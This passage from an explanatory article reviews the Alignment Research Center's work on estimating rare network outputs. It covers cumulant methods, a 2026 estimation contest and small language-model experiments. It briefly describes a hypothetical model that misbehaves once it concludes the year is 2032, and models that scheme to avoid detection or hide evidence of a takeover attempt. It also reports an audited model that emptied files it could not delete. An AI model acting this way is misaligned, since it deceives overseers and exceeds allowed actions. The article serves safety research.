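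Later layers are harder because a ReLU's output no longer follows a bell curve. The method therefore tracks quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and second-order cumulants measure how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a bell curve, so they measure departures from it. At each layer, the method computes how the weights change the cumulants, then approximates the effect of the ReLU. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

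Suppose the network has L hidden layers of n neurons each, and the method tracks cumulants up to order K. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the output's variance,

squared error ≤ constant × (L/n)ᴷ

The method should therefore do best on wide, shallow networks. The researchers proved that, for a fixed depth, it can reach a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling if the required error is small enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activations instead of ReLUs, but the method also worked in experiments with ReLUs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code for its hardware.

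The results for rare events, which sampling tends to miss, are closer to the ultimate goal of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's summary of its tests suggests that the new method can sometimes estimate a probability of one in 10 million to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 100,000 samples would take.

Developers could also train a network to improve one of these estimates instead of its score on sampled examples, so that even a disaster too rare to be sampled could affect training. ARC tried this by training one network to imitate another. It worked, but no better than ordinary training.

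ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. Training starts from a random network, so the next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. ARC expects this to be much harder. In a random network, the low-order cumulants are enough for a good estimate. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. The algorithm would need information about which ones matter, and ARC does not yet know how to produce it.

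That advice is the explanation in ARC's programme. A random network has learned nothing, so the method works without advice. The May result therefore shows that an algorithm can beat sampling by reading weights, but not that anyone can find or use an explanation of what a network has learned.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC then offered prizes for better methods. In 2026, it organised the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests. Contestants wrote programs to estimate the average values of the final neurons in random networks, within a fixed limit on computation. They could use any method, including sampling.

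In the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Many contestants improved on plain random sampling by choosing inputs that were spread evenly in all directions. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a review of the published entries, describes a team that found a new way to approximate the fourth-order cumulants. This cut the squared error by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method, but the error was still about eight times that of evenly spread sampling. AIcrowd removed two entries at the top of the leaderboard whose scores no published technique could explain.

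ARC's conjecture explains why its method performed poorly. L/n was 1/8 in these networks and 1/64 in the four-layer networks from the May paper, so the conjectured limit on a third-order method's error is 8³ = 512 times as high here.

For the second phase, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. This brought L/n back to 1/64, and the ranking of the methods reversed. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, a contestant who was in about tenth place in September, measured an advantage of about 200 to one over sampling. The contest therefore supports ARC's account of when its method works, but the method's advantage depends heavily on the shape of the network.

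The contest also showed that language models can help with this research. Claude wrote all the code for 504aldo's entry, while the contestant chose the directions and ran the experiments. The entry tracks third-order cumulants and approximates much of the fourth-order information with one number per layer, based on measurements from eight networks. It isn't clear why one number is enough. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say ARC is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models, because it wants methods that improve its understanding of estimation.

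Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. The September scores are provisional because the final ranking depends on a rerun with networks that no contestant has seen. Even a decisive win for cumulant methods would not show that they work on trained networks, because all the networks in the contest were random.

### Rare outputs in small language models

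ARC has also tried to estimate the probability of rare events in trained networks, with less success. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described experiments on language models with one, two and four layers and roughly a million weights. The inputs were tokens chosen independently at random. A "catastrophe" meant that the model's top prediction was a particular token, such as "tree".

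The researchers chose tokens that were the model's top output on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and measured the true rates with a billion runs. They then limited each method to about as much computation as 100,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually miss the event entirely.

The best method based on the model's structure ran the model on a sample of inputs and split each final activation into two parts. It then combined the first part of every activation with the second part of every other, so 1,000 real activations gave a million artificial ones. A sorting trick avoided checking each combination separately. The method assumes the two parts are independent, much as ARC's earlier example multiplied the probabilities of three independent conditions.

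The alternative approach, importance sampling, chooses inputs that are more likely to produce the event and then corrects for having chosen them more often. If the sampler draws an input 100 times as often as it would normally appear, each hit on that input counts as a hundredth of a hit. The researchers used gradients to find which tokens made the target output more likely.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the structural method. Plain sampling and a simpler structural method that fitted a bell curve did worst. This isn't a decisive test of ARC's idea, because the structural method used only the final layer and still ran the model on samples, while the importance samplers used gradients, which also depend on the model's internals. But it shows that plain sampling is too weak a baseline, since a structural method that beats it may still do worse than a better way of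 choosing inputs.

Hilton continues to work on structural methods because choosing inputs could fail in the worst case. Suppose a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it invented newspapers from that year, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies in the details. Hilton suggests leaving the details random, for instance by picking the president's name from many options. An estimator might then find three neurons that each check one detail, and determine that the model would misbehave if all three were active, without needing an example of a convincing newspaper.

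Someone still has to specify a range of inputs that includes the dangerous ones. A listener asked Hilton why a probability measured on ordinary inputs should be evidence about adversarial ones. He replied that anyone who trains a model against attacks faces the same difficulty. That is true, but an accurate estimate can still miss a danger if people specify the wrong inputs.

### What an explanation should leave unexplained

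AlgZoo's tasks have exact rules, so the networks' success can in principle be fully explained. Language models also learn arbitrary facts about the world, and David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks the programme is most likely to fail on these.

GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack". These words go together because of American history, not because of the network, so ARC should accept that fact when explaining the network. But if ARC also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the training data, it would miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection. ARC therefore needs a way to decide which facts to accept and which to explain further.

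Demanding too much explanation is also a problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards neat explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never explain why the model behaves well. ARC's answer was that the explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model does, but Matolcsi never understood how to make this precise.

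One defender of the programme replied that training already solves a similar problem. A network memorises "Barack Obama" but learns a general rule for falling fruit, without being told to do either, because both improve its predictions. A well-designed search for explanations might likewise memorise in some cases and generalise in others. Matolcsi objected that training only has to find whatever improves predictions, whereas the search must also find scheming that doesn't affect them. An ARC researcher later agreed that the programme cannot avoid the problem in any realistic use.

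The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since developed a partial reply, which Michael Winer describes in its June 2026 account of its plans. He separates the model from the data. Training may have shaped the model to fool its testers, but nothing has shaped the world to do so. Researchers can therefore use samples to learn, for example, how often people ask for homework help, then deduce from the weights how the model will respond. In simple cases, this is more accurate than running the model on the same samples. ARC has spent little time on the idea, and it leaves open which facts inside the model need explaining.

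### The cost of finding explanations

Even if good explanations exist, they may take too much computation to find. Christiano presents ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it, which he rates at "less than 50-50".

The argument for the second bet comes from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them. Training finds much more complicated patterns automatically, so a similar automatic search might explain them.

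Mathematics also offers possible counterexamples. Matolcsi mentions the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but Matolcsi and colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC would have to say that the conjecture is false or that people have missed the explanation.

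The 432-weight network is more direct evidence against the second bet, because training produced it automatically and ARC's researchers have not explained it despite substantial effort. But they worked largely by hand, and the bet is about an automatic search that does not yet exist. Christiano says ARC is prepared to drop any method that scales less well than training itself.

Timing could also be a problem, because ARC wants to record a network's structure as training creates it. Matolcsi notes that a company might just continue training a base model it built years earlier. ARC would then have missed the period when most of the structure formed, and might have to ask the company to restart training from scratch.

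### Deciding what counts as a catastrophe

An estimator can calculate the chance of a catastrophe only if people first define catastrophe exactly. One idea at ARC was to have a weaker, trusted model examine each of a stronger model's actions at length. This would be too slow for everyday use, but it would give the estimator something precise to calculate, namely how often the weaker model would flag an action. ARC would still have to work out which parts of the stronger model affect that frequency, and Matolcsi knew of no plan for doing so.

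Christiano would estimate the probability that people would find something badly wrong if they investigated what the model had done. This probability should jump when the model is trying to take over, even though the estimator would never identify the attempt. The method would fail if the model could hide the evidence from investigators. Christiano suggests asking what they would find if they first shut down every AI system, but considers even that "far from bulletproof".

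Another reader of Christiano's essay objects that no amount of information about a model's internals can settle what counts as aligned. Whether an employee has done what a manager wanted depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager got wrong and who else was affected, and the same is true of a model. This is right, but it also applies to research on nameable features, where researchers still have to decide which behaviour is bad.

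ARC's approach makes the difficulty worse because people have to decide in advance what to ask about. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview, a latent for guilt led people to an episode in which the model had emptied files it could not delete, and they then judged whether this mattered. An estimator would have flagged the episode only if someone had already asked a question that covered it. Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is choosing what to align a model to.

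### The stated odds

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to use those explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. Christiano gave this estimate while recruiting for ARC, so it is unlikely to be too pessimistic. Matolcsi puts the chance close to zero, but says that ARC's researchers usually put it at 10–20%. All these figures are personal judgements by people who know the work well.

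Even a 10% chance of success could justify the effort. Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that current methods of aligning and controlling AI will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. Because ARC is now making a specific technical bet, Christiano also thinks that if the bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
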